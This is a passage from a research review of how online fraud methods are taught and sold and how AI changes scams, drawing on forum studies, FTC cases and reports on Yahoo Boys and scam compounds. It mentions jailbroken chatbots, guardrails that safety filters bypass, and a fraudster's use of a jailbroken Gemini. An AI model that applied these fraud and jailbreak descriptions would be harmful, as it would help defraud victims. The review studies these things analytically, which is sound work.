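By late 2024 members complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream models were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some turned to older, slower and less capable models that they could run offline. In 2026 the jailbreaks they discussed were more elaborate, another sign that the simple ones no longer worked. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough difficulty and cost to stop amateurs from building anything large on top of a model, even though determined people get past them. They also noticed sellers charging by the picture for AI-made nude images in 2023, which suggests that ordinary users could not easily make their own, and they propose tracking such prices to measure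 how well guardrails work.

All of this applies to requests that look harmful, but romance fraud consists of messages that look kind. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations they were tested on. Guardrails are therefore probably least effective in the part of the script where AI helps most, because comforting a lonely person looks the same whatever the motive.

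#### Content farms and side income

The main users of AI were people who already ran high-volume, low-profit schemes, such as the content websites and e-books of hustle culture. They also used it to run large numbers of social media accounts and to produce logos and sales copy for dubious cryptocurrencies. From 2024, many of the website owners among them complained of falling income, because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and because Google had begun to answer questions at the top of its results page. They responded by generating more pages. Some also tried to get chatbots to mention their products. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot drew on for a niche subject, but admitted that this had brought no extra visitors.

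These schemes still took plenty of work. People copied text back and forth, edited it to sound human and introduced automated posts gradually so that platforms would not ban them. A beginner could start one in an afternoon, but that was largely true before AI. Once everyone can copy a method, it soon earns very little.

#### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. The largest change was in coding. Forum members began using Anthropic's Claude in large numbers from January, as the software industry did, and again mostly for generic programming. Beginners posted many complaints about projects they could not fix.

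Members also began to complain that they had finished software with AI's help but could not make money from it. Prices for freelance coding fell, and some members were supplementing fraud income with low-paid manual work. Others sold would-be fraudsters fake access to premium AI accounts. Members mostly used AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, for tedious administrative work and running bots. They also talked more about racks of real phones that make automated accounts look like ordinary users, a sign that platform defences, and the cost of getting past them, now took up much of their attention.

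#### Who is missing

The study covers only posts on open forums, so it leaves out invite-only groups and people who never post. Hughes and colleagues also say that forum communities like these may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube, but they argue that the forums remain large and active and that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have spread to them. That seems likely for hacking tools but much less certain for consumer fraud, because so little of that activity showed up on the forums.

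### One operator and his assistant

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* is the most detailed account of a single person making larger gains. In May 2026 the company found the exposed working files of a Russian-speaking man who had run a Telegram channel since 2021 while posing as a patriotic American, aimed mainly at followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. From September 2025 he relied on AI, chiefly a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini. The AI turned his Russian prompts into English posts in the voice of a veteran, set up servers, repaired code and guessed likely variations of people's passwords. He paid almost nothing because he used 73 access keys that he had probably stolen. Trend Micro estimates that the work would once have taken a team of writers, social media managers, IT workers and programmers.

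His gains were small by comparison. He had about 17,000 subscribers, broke into 29 website administrator accounts, infiltrated at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. A planned token sale ended before it made any meaningful money. The chatbot he had built to keep subscribers engaged was not working when the researchers examined it. He once woke to find that his program had posted every 20 minutes all night, mixing Russian slang with patriotic slogans.

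Trend Micro is only partly right to call him low-skilled. He did not write his own malware, and he relied on AI for nearly all the technical work. But he had run the channel for more than four years before he made AI central to it, so he may have built much of his audience during that time. He also knew where to buy stolen passwords and which jobs to delegate, which a newcomer with the same model would have had to learn first. Trend Micro also concludes that AI enlarges an operation without guaranteeing that it succeeds.

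### Products for the compounds

Scam compounds have gone further, largely because other businesses sell them finished AI products. The translation product in Di Girolamo's report works inside 14 social media and messaging platforms, covers more than 100 languages and can translate every chat back into Chinese for supervisors. In the 13-product suite, one program runs conversations on 15 platforms from a single screen, drafts automatic replies and helps pass a target from one scammer to another. Another reports on what workers do at their desks. AI therefore replaces some of the management work in a compound, which a beginner working alone doesn't have to do.

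Di Girolamo infers from the developers' heavy marketing on Telegram, cryptocurrency payments and hidden ownership that they had scammers in mind. He usually writes "likely", which is reasonable because the companies advertised to Chinese firms that wanted to sell abroad, and a legitimate exporter could use most of the features. He couldn't identify exactly which models one program ran on because its code was encrypted. The 13-product suite closed in December 2025, after its operators announced that hackers had crippled it.

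The Associated Press, which investigated the same products with C4ADS, asked the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs to trace the buyers' money. Scammers who had bought the software took in tens of millions of dollars. So serious criminals do pay for AI, but this total doesn't measure how much AI earned them, since they would have stolen a good deal without it. OpenAI banned three accounts after the AP shared its findings, which suggests that the company's own monitoring had missed them.

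AI companies could answer some of these questions from their own records, but they choose which cases to publish. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 a largely automated break-in involving cyber-espionage groups. Critics doubted that the AI had worked as well as the company suggested, and the case doesn't show what a novice with a tutorial can do.

### Why the findings differ

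The findings disagree mostly because they describe different groups. A scam compound already has accounts, fake websites and a way to launder money. It is limited by how many conversations its workers can hold and in how many languages, and AI raises both limits. AI also lets amateurs on forums hold more conversations, but most of them have few victims to talk to and nowhere safe to put the money, so the extra capacity earns them little.

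The studies also cover different skills. Hughes and colleagues focus on hacking, where ready-made tools had made technical skill less important long before ChatGPT. The romance trial tested warmth and persistence, which tutorials taught badly and language models do well. Both results are consistent with AI having done little to turn amateurs into hackers and quite a lot to make them plausible correspondents.

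In the Trend Micro case, one man produced what used to take a team, but he earned very little and had few known victims. His many posts could easily be mistaken for success.

None of this evidence is very recent by the standards of AI. The forum data stop in July 2026, and models have become much stronger since. The romance trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were several generations old by that date, and the insiders who called trafficked labour cheaper than AI were going by 2024 and 2025 prices. Several of the obstacles amateurs described look temporary, including chatbots that give themselves away and programs a beginner cannot repair. If models become cheaper to use than forced labour, compounds will have a strong reason to automate the trust-building as well. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that human scammers may soon be unnecessary.

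Better models help less with obstacles that other people control. A bank can still freeze an account and a platform can still delete a profile, however well the scammer writes. An AI agent might open replacement accounts faster than a person could, but as of July 2026 forum members had shown little sign of using agents that way.

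## Why people sell instructions instead of only using them

Anyone who teaches a profitable fraud trains competitors and creates more people who could tell the police about it. Yet the forum behind the eWhoring script had 297 tutorial threads. There is evidence for two explanations, that the methods pay less than their instructors suggest and that teaching brings in something extra.

### Why sell a $2,000 card for 50 cents?

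*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 Microsoft Research paper by Herley and Florêncio, starts from a similar puzzle. Criminals then traded stolen data in chat channels that almost anyone could join by picking a username. Sellers asked between 50 cents and $12 for a stolen card number, even when the card had several thousand dollars available. If a thief couldn't turn the card into cash, someone else should have been willing to do it for less than 99% of the money.

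One explanation uses the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose that used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, that owners will sell for any price above their car's quality, and that buyers would pay one and a half times the quality if they could see it. Because they can't see it, they base their offers on the average quality of the cars for sale. At a price of 0.8, only cars of quality 0.8 or lower are for sale. Their average quality is 0.4, so buyers will pay only 0.6. The same shortfall occurs at every price, so nobody trades, even though each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

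Stolen card numbers are harder to judge than cars. A seller can sell one number to ten people, or take the payment and send nothing. Traders called such sellers "rippers". Buyers allow for them by offering less, which in effect taxes every honest sale. To illustrate how large this tax could be, Herley and Florêncio suppose that a working card allows $35 of fraud on average after banks block most attempts, that it sells for $3.50, and that buyers want to double their money. Those figures are consistent only if rippers make 80% of the sales. From 1,000 sales, honest sellers would earn $700 and rippers $2,800.

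The 80% figure depends entirely on the assumptions, and Herley and Florêncio point out that none of the studies they relied on had recorded a completed sale. There was direct evidence of cheating, though. In one channel, 22% of the card numbers people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that real card numbers pass.

Herley and Florêncio conclude that offenders who make good money form stable groups and deal with partners they know. Those left in the open channels are newcomers, people looking for such partners, people who have something they can't use themselves, and cheats.

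A low price is weaker evidence that a method is worthless than that a stolen card is. A thief who sells a card gives up whatever the buyer takes from it, but someone who sells a method can keep using it and loses only the income that extra competition takes away. However, a tutorial is even harder for a buyer to judge than a card, because nobody can assess a lesson without reading it, and an instructor who shows it has given it away. Instructors therefore advertise with proof of income, which is easy to fake. One trader in the chat channels posted a screenshot of a bank account holding $21,431.18, and Herley and Florêncio remark that altering the balance would have been easy. Forum buyers have slightly better information, because members build up a reputation under one name, whereas a ripper in a chat channel could pick a new one.

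### What the instructor earns

Whether teaching a method is profitable depends on how quickly new users reduce its income. Suppose a scheme earns $300 a week at first, in line with the few hundred dollars that Hughes and colleagues reported for small AI schemes on forums, and its income falls by 10% each week as other people discover it. Someone who keeps the method private will earn $3,000 in total. If selling a guide doubles the rate of decline to 20%, the scheme will earn only $1,500, and the instructor has to sell 30 guides at $50 to make up the difference. With 100 buyers, the instructor earns $6,500 in total.

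By the fifteenth week, the same scheme earns about $69 a week, and seven sales would cover what the instructor loses by sharing it. The price and the rates of decline are assumptions, but under any similar ones, the less a method still earns, the fewer learners an instructor needs to make teaching worthwhile. An instructor who never made money from the method loses no income by teaching it.

Offenders seem to pass on methods that have become less effective, as forum members do with worn-out scripts. Herley and Florêncio suspected that people who had tried spam or phishing and found it unprofitable would turn to selling services to others "who have yet to reach that conclusion". Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied had similar suspicions. In a 2023 thread about AI influencers, one said that by the time YouTubers were discussing the idea, only beginners would find it new.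 Another thought that people who succeeded would avoid attention, most others would fail, and a few of those who failed would become "gurus" who pretended to be successful. These are the opinions of two anonymous members, but they had watched many such schemes come and go.

Many instructors charge nothing and earn from what the learner buys next. On the eWhoring forum, instructors who wrote tutorials also sold sets of images. Herley and Florêncio compare this kind of trade to the Klondike gold rush. More than 100,000 people set out for the Klondike, and fewer than 4,000 found gold. Prospectors spent an average of $1,000 each, or about $100 million in total, while the whole field produced about $50 million. Seattle merchants alone sold over $25 million worth of goods to people on their way north. The merchants' income depended on how many people set out, and hardly at all on how many found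 gold.

Advertising income works similarly. Meta, for example, runs a programme that pays creators according to engagement (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026, *Briefing*). A video about easy money can earn its maker income from every viewer, including those who never try the method. An instructor can also collect a commission on software or web hosting that the lesson recommends. These rewards favour methods that sound easy and exciting, regardless of how much they earn for the people who use them.

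Other instructors take a share of what learners bring in. The established romance fraudsters in Ghana paid newcomers a percentage and kept the rest, so their own income depended on teaching well. In multi-level marketing, members earn partly by recruiting other members. The Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates (May 11-15, 2026)* (2026) describes a case in which the FTC and the state of Nevada accused the people behind IM Mastery Academy of using false or baseless earnings claims to persuade consumers to buy into such a business. The case did not involve AI, but sellers of AI training have since used a similar structure.

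Some instructors post free tutorials mainly to earn reputation on the forums, which also helps them sell things later. AI may be weakening this reward. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to write long bulleted explanations of basic security topics purely to collect reputation, which irritated other members. One publicly mocked a user who had changed his name and was posting chatbot text to try to pass as a cryptocurrency expert.

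### Learners as victims

A phishing kit is a ready-made copy of a bank's or shop's website that sends whatever visitors type to the person who installed it. By 2008 people were giving such kits away on underground sites, some with detailed instructions. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish*, collected 503 different working kits in two months. They installed each on a test server, automatically filled in its forms with invented details, and recorded where the details went.

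Of the 353 free phishing kits from download sites, 129 (37%) sent the stolen details to an address hidden in the code as well as to the kit's user. So did 61 of the 150 kits (41%) that the researchers took from live phishing sites. Twenty of these live kits sent details to hidden addresses that also appeared in the free kits, which suggests that the users hadn't noticed. The kit's author received stolen passwords while someone else found a server, sent the emails and took most of the risk. Cova and colleagues concluded that the kits had two sets of victims, the people who typed in their details and the inexperienced phishers.

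The researchers could download a live kit only if its user had left the package on a server that let visitors list its files, so their sample leans towards careless users. Experienced phishers may have avoided the trick more often. The figures are also 18 years old, but they are still good evidence of what can happen when a beginner relies on a tool they can't read.

The sale of fake access to AI accounts, which Hughes and colleagues saw in 2026, grew out of a real trade. Forum members want cheap premium accounts because they quickly reach the usage limits of ordinary ones, and a market in OpenAI credit appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. In the first half of 2026, the researchers and forum members themselves noticed a marked increase in obvious scams, mostly by sellers who claimed to be reselling access to Claude but had none. Buyers who are cheated on a criminal forum can't easily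 complain to anyone.

Herley and Florêncio reasoned that if emptying bank accounts were easy, nobody would waste time cheating strangers out of 50 cents. They inferred that the cheats knew better than their victims how little phishing and spam usually earned. The inference is reasonable for the chat channels of 2009, but less safe when someone runs a real fraud and also sells worthless guides to it.

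Herley and Florêncio argue that cheated learners still do considerable harm to other people. In their example, an expert phisher gets 100 passwords for every million emails delivered, and a beginner gets one. The beginner earns almost nothing, but banks and email companies still have to deal with a million emails, and people lose trust in the messages they receive. One spam campaign they cite sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,731.88. A beginner whose kit has a backdoor can do more damage than one whose kit doesn't, because each stolen password reaches two criminals.

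### Courses in making money with AI

Some AI methods consist of teaching other methods. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2024 forum tutorial on using ChatGPT to write e-books for sale. It advises readers to choose a popular subject, such as cryptocurrency, dropshipping (selling goods online without holding stock) or affiliate marketing (earning commission on other people's products). A reader who picks one of these will write another guide to making money, without necessarily having made any. Forum members know that such guides vary in quality. When a newcomer asked in early 2025 for courses on running automated social media accounts, a more experienced member replied that many were outdated or overpriced.

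YouTubers and forum members have also offered advice on AI influencers, which are invented people with real followers. A few draw large audiences. In March 2026, the journalists Silverman and Mantzarlis described ten Instagram accounts with nearly 3 million followers combined. The accounts showed AI-generated women beside celebrities in faked photographs, then directed followers to paid adult content. None disclosed that its images were AI-generated. The most popular, a supposed soldier with a million followers, also had a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site with fairly strict rules on AI content. OnlyFans told the journalists that it had checked the identity of the account's owner. The pictures there seemed to show a real woman who kept her face hidden.

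Silverman and Mantzarlis report followers, not income, and they looked for accounts that had succeeded. Their ten accounts are therefore consistent with the forum member's guess that nearly all imitators would fail, though someone selling a course could point to the soldier as proof that the method works.

Invented success stories take the place of real ones. Tom's Guide's *'If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?'*, published in July 2026, reports that AI-generated stories about millionaires were flooding social media. The article begins with one about "Mira", a character with 30 million weekly views whose 22-year-old creator supposedly received $6,500 from an energy drink company for a single post. Instructors used to need at least one successful student to advertise, but a model can now write the student's story and produce the pictures, and viewers have no simple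 way to check either.

In the Chinese-speaking world, some sellers have combined AI training with pyramid recruitment. *全球華人區最新AI培訓與變現為名義的新型直銷資金盤詐騙套路防詐分析* (張 and 陳, 2026), a warning published on a Taiwanese news site, describes the usual sequence. Short videos promise that anyone, even a 70-year-old, can earn over 10,000 yuan a month with AI. Viewers join a free chat group and get three days of lessons. On the fourth day, fake students report their earnings. On the fifth, the instructor announces that the real secrets are taught only in person, for 199 yuan.

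The event sells software that supposedly makes advertisements at the press of a button and earns its owner a share when companies buy them. Packages cost from 8,800 to 26,800 yuan. People who buy ten packages become regional agents and collect a share of what their recruits earn. According to 張 and 陳, both the business and the earnings in the software are fictitious. In their account, a foreigner posing as a former OpenAI researcher endorses the product, and assistants surround people who have not yet paid and ask whether they lack faith in their country.

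This evidence is weak because half of the article is a dramatised story about a 60-year-old woman, and the writers, one of them a lawyer, don't identify a company or a court case. But the sequence of free lessons, displays of income and then a much more expensive offer closely resembles the sales method that the FTC describes in the United States.

### The Trade Commission's cases

The best-documented American example is the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Publishing.com, LLC*, which the agency announced in April 2026 and issued in July. Publishing.com sold courses on publishing e-books and audiobooks. It launched its main course in 2019 as Audio Income Academy and renamed it Audiobook Impact Academy in 2022. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the course became AI Publishing Academy.

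The company advertised on Facebook and YouTube with free training videos, in which it claimed to have a foolproof system and offered the details only to buyers. The course usually cost $1,995, and coaches then encouraged students to add a $9,800 programme that included AI software for drafting books. In promotional emails, the company described earning $1,000 to $3,000 a month for an hour's work a day. In one video, co-founder Christian Mikkelsen addressed why anyone would sell such a system by holding up a bank balance with the caption "I don't need the money" and saying he was sharing what he knew.

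According to the FTC, many buyers made no profit. Some discovered costs that the company's ads had left out, and one reported losing over $49,000 on advertising alone. Another complained that the company made most of its money "selling the AI publishing dream". The "no questions asked" refund had many conditions in the small print. At one point, buyers who missed a three-day deadline had to publish a book of at least 25,000 words, or a two-hour audiobook, before the company would consider a refund.

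The FTC also said that Publishing.com offered free coaching in exchange for five-star reviews, ran a testimonial contest with a $10,000 prize, and sometimes made refunds conditional on a positive testimonial. Some of the satisfied customers on its website were employees. So a careful buyer who looked for reviews would have found thousands, including plenty from real people who spoke well of the course.

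These are allegations that the company settled, and a complaint naturally uses the worst examples. The complaint does not count the buyers who made money. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said that most buyers had never reached the advertised income. That is consistent with the company's own emails, which credited "hundreds" of students, out of thousands of buyers, with earning $1,000 to $3,000 a month.

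Other businesses offered to do the work for the buyer. Click Profit promised to build and run online shops on Amazon, Walmart and TikTok, and charged between $45,000 and $75,000 upfront, according to Shibu (2025), in *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers*. About 14% of the 230 shops had no sales, and around a third had sold less than $5,000 of goods in total, before Amazon and Click Profit took their fees, according to PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*. These figures are better evidence than customer complaints because they came from Amazon and cover shops whose owners never complained.

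FBA Machine, which sold AI-powered online shops, was an existing business that had changed its name, like Publishing.com. It had previously traded as Passive Scaling, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*. In another FTC case, Ecommerce Empire Builders offered "AI-powered" training for almost $2,000 or a ready-made shop for tens of thousands. In an earlier case, filed in 2023, the sellers ran shops for clients and also taught people to run their own with a "proven system" and AI. Most clients lost significant amounts, partly because Amazon and Walmart kept suspending the shops.

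Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair, was the largest of these operations. The final orders in its case bar the defendants from misleading buyers about earnings, testimonials or AI, the National Law Review reported. The table compares what five of the businesses took with what the FTC obtained.

| Business | Scale, according to the FTC | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
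| Growth Cave | About $50 million taken since 2020 | Ban on selling business opportunities; judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended (2026) | FTC; National Law Review |
| FBA Machine | More than $15 million taken | Permanent ban on selling business opportunities (2025) | Frankfurt Kurnit |
| Click Profit | At least $14 million lost | Operators give up cash, real estate and other property for refunds (2025) | Shibu; FTC |
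| Air AI | Millions of dollars taken from entrepreneurs and small firms | Ban on selling business opportunities; $50,000 payable out of an $18 million judgment (2026) | CFO Dive; FTC |
| Publishing.com | Thousands of buyers | $1.5 million; restrictions on claims about earnings, refunds and reviews (2026) | FTC; FTC |

Growth Cave, FBA Machine and Click Profit together took around $79 million from people who thought they were buying a legitimate business. That is far more than any forum member has described earning from an AI scheme. The FTC picks large and blatant cases, so the typical course seller must earn much less.

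Sellers often keep most of the money or have already spent it. Air AI's operators have to pay less than 0.3% of the judgment because they couldn't afford more. Publishing.com had thousands of customers, but its $1.5 million payment is about what 750 people would have paid for the basic course. A ban on future business may deter a seller more than these sums.

### Worthless courses, dishonest sellers and lessons in fraud

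A seller can legally charge $2,000 for lessons in a method that stopped working two years ago, as long as the advertising doesn't mislead buyers about what the course contains or what people earn from it. Under the FTC's order, Publishing.com can keep selling its courses if it has a reasonable basis for its earnings claims and honours its refunds. Air AI's owners, however, can no longer sell business opportunities of any kind.

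Few people would pay $2,000 for a course if the seller admitted that most students earned nothing, so sellers of worthless courses are under constant pressure to exaggerate. A seller who exaggerates earnings begins to defraud the buyer. In its complaint, the FTC accuses Publishing.com of exaggerating earnings and of using deceptive refund terms and misleading testimonials, but it doesn't object to the method itself. Although readers who pay for a chatbot-written book with an invented author's name may feel cheated too, the FTC brought its case on behalf of the people who bought the course.

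Lessons in fraud should be judged by what the learner must do to someone else. A phishing kit works only if a stranger believes that a fake bank page is real, and the eWhoring tutorials depended on buyers believing they were dealing with a woman who wasn't there. The AI influencer method falls between these and the e-book course. Fanvue, the subscription site that most of the Instagram accounts led to, allows AI-generated content, so a persona labelled as artificial could earn money there without deceiving anyone. The accounts that Silverman and Mantzarlis found had left out the label. A course on AI influencers can cover the same tools and sites either way, but it becomes a lesson in deception if the instructor leaves out the advice to label the persona as artificial.

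Instructors who teach fraud may also cheat their learners, as the kit authors did, but those who don't are probably more dangerous. A fraud guide that works as advertised, with an honest refund policy and real testimonials, would not fit any of the three counts against Publishing.com, and its customers would have no reason to complain to the FTC. Complaints would have to come from the customers' victims, who are unlikely to know about the guide.

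## How instructions reach new offenders

People who sell fraud guides can't advertise as openly as Publishing.com did, so many use several platforms. They display money in public posts, perhaps teach part of a method, and send interested viewers to a messaging channel for the rest. From there, a learner may buy a class or find a mentor.

Researchers have studied these stages separately, in different groups of people, so nobody knows how many viewers of a first video go on to attempt a fraud.

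### From the first post to the messaging channel

Learners often see displays of money before they receive any instruction. Bekkers and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Recruiting money mules on Instagram*, examined 43 Dutch accounts that were probably recruiting money mules. Most showed a luxurious life, with bundles of banknotes and expensive accessories, and promised large, quick earnings. Most of the recruiters didn't approach anyone; once they had a following, people willing to lend their bank accounts contacted them.

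In *Yahoo Boys*, O'Brien describes advertisements for fraud lessons on TikTok, Telegram, Facebook and the document-sharing site Scribd. The posts invited people to leave their jobs and come and learn, and showed wads of dollars and what looked like a diamond-encrusted watch. "Yahoo Boys" is a loose name for West African online fraudsters, many of them in Nigeria, who share their methods openly.

Such posts appear alongside a lot of ordinary hustle-culture content. AMLTRIX, a compliance firm, reviewed more than 2,300 Instagram posts under 23 hashtags about quick money and judged that about 24% were probably recruiting people to move criminal proceeds, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Instagram posts fuel surge in money mule recruitment schemes* (2025). The share across Instagram must be far lower, because the firm chose hashtags it already considered risky. Even under these hashtags, most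 posts were not clearly recruiting anyone, and a beginner would have trouble telling which ones were.

Instructors with a reputation don't need to show off much money. *How to Win Followers and Scamfluence People* (Burgess, 2025) profiles a man whom Yahoo Boys consult when they want new scams. He never shows his face and wouldn't give Burgess his real name, but Burgess had listened to so many of his videos and voice notes that he recognised the man's voice on the phone. An instructor can build a personal following while staying anonymous.

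The same man seems to use YouTube to bring people to Telegram. According to Frank on Fraud's *Yahoo Boy Reveals His Deepfake AI Scam Secrets*, a YouTube channel apparently linked to his Telegram channel released more than ten supposedly educational videos on AI voice cloning in one month. Most of what such videos teach is legal, and many viewers have harmless reasons to watch them. The Telegram channel had fraud methods, deepfake software and inspirational advice. A third article on Yahoo Boys and AI, in SecurityBrief Asia, also uses him as its example, so these accounts are good evidence of how one successful instructor works but weaker evidence of what is typical.

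Some instructors teach *sextortion*, in which an offender threatens to publish real or fake sexual pictures of a victim unless the victim pays. WIRED found Yahoo Boys giving away sextortion scripts while selling albums of photographs and advertising fake social media accounts. Paul Raffile, an analyst who tracks these groups, told O'Brien that experienced blackmailers were also recruiting lower-level scammers from their followers.

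Comments may help a doubtful viewer decide, because earlier viewers can report that a method worked or that the seller cheated them. But the owner of a video can delete complaints, and many Telegram channels allow only the owner to post.

### Which channels reach people, and which ones people trust

In 2024, WIRED journalists found Yahoo Boys operating openly on six platforms. They counted 20 TikTok accounts, about 12 YouTube accounts, over 80 of the group's scripts on Scribd, about ten Telegram channels, about 12 WhatsApp channels, and 16 Facebook groups with nearly 200,000 members combined. Many of the groups had "Yahoo Boys" in their names. The count includes only what the journalists found, and the membership total may count some people more than once.

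Telegram channels that share criminal material have large audiences. Saha Roy, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied 339 such channels with more than 23.8 million followers in total, an average of about 70,000 each. They trained a language model to recognise malicious posts, with 96% accuracy, and analysed 53,605 posts from February to May 2024. The channels offered stolen passwords, hacking tools and scams, as well as pirated software and media. The follower total therefore includes anyone who follows a channel only for free films, and it may count people who follow several channels more than once.

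Instructors find it hard to leave Telegram because their audience is there. Over three months, the security company Check Point identified about 3 million Telegram invite links in underground communities, according to Tech Economy. It found less than 6% as many for Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. One criminal group moved to a smaller app in early 2025 but returned after too few of its followers came along.

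The table compares the main channels. The measures of size count different things, so they are examples rather than a ranking.

| Channel | Who can find it | What a beginner can judge it by | An example of its size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Usually anyone who registers | Members' reputations and public complaints | 2,401 people posted in one forum's eWhoring tutorial threads | Hutchings and Pastrana |
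| Telegram broadcast channels | Anyone with the name or a link | Only what the owner posts | 339 criminal channels with 23.8 million followers | Saha Roy and colleagues |
| TikTok | Anyone, including people who weren't looking for it | The display of money, and comments | 20 Yahoo Boys accounts | WIRED |
| YouTube | Anyone who searches | A demonstration on screen, and comments | A dozen Yahoo Boys accounts | WIRED |
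| Document-sharing sites | Anyone who searches | The text alone | More than 80 scripts on Scribd | WIRED |
| Scam schools | People who answer an advertisement or know a member | An instructor they meet in person | 25 arrests in one raid in Nigeria | O’Brien |

The easiest channels to find give beginners the least help. Scripts on Scribd offer no way to ask questions, and TikTok videos last only a minute or so. Forums are the main exception, because outsiders can read both the tutorials and members' arguments about whether they work. Beginners who want feedback on an actual conversation with a target generally need a private chat, a class or an acquaintance.

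### Four Telegram channels in 2026

*‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics*, published on 16 October 2026, is the most recent study of what these channels offer. Its publisher, Open Measures, makes software for tracking harmful content online and already collects posts from many Telegram channels. To separate Yahoo Boys from other criminal sellers, the study covered only channels and groups with "yahoo" in their names, including everything posted there since the start of the year.

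Most of the posts came from a handful of channels. The study concentrates on four of these, all one-way broadcast channels, which published 6,629 posts in total. One no longer had "yahoo" in its name, and the researchers suspected that its owner had renamed it. They kept it in the study after reading its posts, which expressed a clear connection to Yahoo Boys. If the count runs up to the day of publication, the four channels together posted about 23 times a day, an average of nearly six posts each.

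In the channels and groups that Open Measures examined, people discussed using generative AI models, face-swapping software and voice cloning to make their scams more convincing. Some group leaders sold "VIP classes" and "AI tools packages" to subscribers who wanted to improve. The classes resemble the expensive second product that legitimate course sellers offer. The packages save learners from having to choose and set up software, as ready-made scripts do for beginners on hacking forums.

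Open Measures says its findings give only a partial view of Yahoo Boys' activity on Telegram. Its search for channels with "yahoo" in their names also favours instructors who are selling something, because they have the most to gain from being found by strangers. Friends who share a good method among themselves have no reason to advertise it. The search would also miss instructors who use another name, perhaps because they fear the police.

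Posts on a broadcast channel show what its owner offers, but not how many people bought a class, whether it taught them anything, or whether they went on to defraud someone. The search collected posts on any subject, so 6,629 isn't the number of posts about AI. All the posts are from 2026, so they can't show on their own whether the use of AI is growing. The study is good evidence that instructors now openly sell AI as part of fraud lessons, but not of how much fraud results from those lessons.

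### Scam schools and apprenticeships

Some lessons take place in person. Nigerian schools for online fraud are known as "Hustle Kingdoms" or academies. O'Brien reports that anti-corruption officers raided a suspected one in Benin City, arrested 25 people, and seized laptops, phones and six expensive cars. Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission said at the time of the arrests that intelligence had indicated the suspects were using the apartment as a "yahoo academy". The group could also have been an ordinary fraud gang, or both a gang and a school if students were defrauding real victims.

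According to the intelligence analysts O'Brien interviewed, recruits to these schools learn to write opening messages and blackmail scripts and to use apps that change a voice or swap a face during a video call. A YouTube video can demonstrate the same apps, but in person an instructor can also fix a learner's laptop, and the learner can watch someone else deal with a victim.

The Ghanaian romance fraudsters whom Abubakari and colleagues interviewed also learned in person, but from relatives and friends rather than in a classroom. One man told his elder brother that he wanted to join, and his brother bought him a laptop and started teaching him. Newcomers also received help such as equipment and introductions, and owed loyalty and discretion in return. The offenders spent their free time together in game centres, where the researchers held some of the interviews.

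Personal teaching reaches few people at a time, and one arrest can end it. But it solves the beginner's problem of whom to trust. A learner who has seen a brother's income has better evidence than a screenshot that the method pays, and can complain to him if the teaching is poor.

### Why a chatbot doesn't replace the group

Criminologists use the term *social learning* for the way people pick up an offence from those around them, including the techniques, the routines and the reasons for thinking it is acceptable. Abubakari and colleagues point out that romance fraud requires little more than a smartphone, internet access and the right acquaintances. Much of what newcomers learn is therefore how to handle people and how to think about what they're doing.

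Part of what new offenders learn is vocabulary. The Ghanaian offenders called victims "clients" and the fraud "the game". SecurityBrief Asia reports that Yahoo Boys call their ready-made messages "formats", and its writer found a shared online folder full of them. Such words make fraud sound like ordinary work, and newcomers show that they belong by using them correctly.

Offenders' standing in their community matters too. Successful offenders in the Ghanaian study supported relatives and gave money to religious institutions and community projects. One said that people had begun to understand that the fraud "is not that bad". Young people who see this learn that a fraudster can be generous and respected, which they would learn far less well from a tutorial. Online, the closest equivalent is the reputation that members build on a forum, where newcomers come for company as well as lessons.

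A chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at any hour without mocking them, and it can even provide some company. But its approval gives them no standing with anyone else, and it can't vouch for them to other offenders. Contacts among offenders have practical value. The Ghanaian fraudsters worked in groups because they found it more profitable than working alone, and they used contacts in other countries to receive the money. AI gives lone beginners little help with cashing out, so for many of them an acquaintance with a usable foreign bank account may be more useful than a better chatbot.

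Belonging to the group also has costs. Some experienced offenders paid spiritual specialists for rituals that were supposed to make victims pay or keep the police away. One former offender concluded that these specialists were "also scamming the scammers". Newer recruits seldom paid them, perhaps because they hadn't yet earned much.

### Who responds

Follower counts show how many people see such offers, but not how many would act on one. Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, came closer to measuring this by placing fake recruitment advertisements for money mules on Instagram and counting the clicks. Lending a bank card, as money mules do, takes much less commitment than learning to run a fraud, but both offers promise quick money.

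The advertisements targeted Dutch users aged 18 to 25 in six municipalities. Each told people they could earn money with their bank card and added one of three messages: they would soon have a few thousand euros, others had done it before, or it was completely legal. The researchers had taken these themes from real recruiters. Users who clicked "Contact us" reached a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign.

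The researchers ran two 19-day campaigns. In the first, in December 2021, Instagram tried to reach as many people as possible and showed them an advertisement about once each. In the second, in February 2022, it tried to get as many clicks as possible and showed people an advertisement about four times on average. The table shows the share of people reached who clicked.

| Message | First campaign | Second campaign |
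|---|---|---|
| You will soon have thousands | 0.30% | 2.36% |
| It is completely legal | 0.27% | 2.14% |
| Others did it before you | 0.16% | 1.63% |
| All advertisements | 0.25% | 2.04% |

Altogether, the advertisements reached an estimated 92,963 people, and 906 (about 1%) clicked. The campaigns cost about €6,270, or roughly €7 per click.

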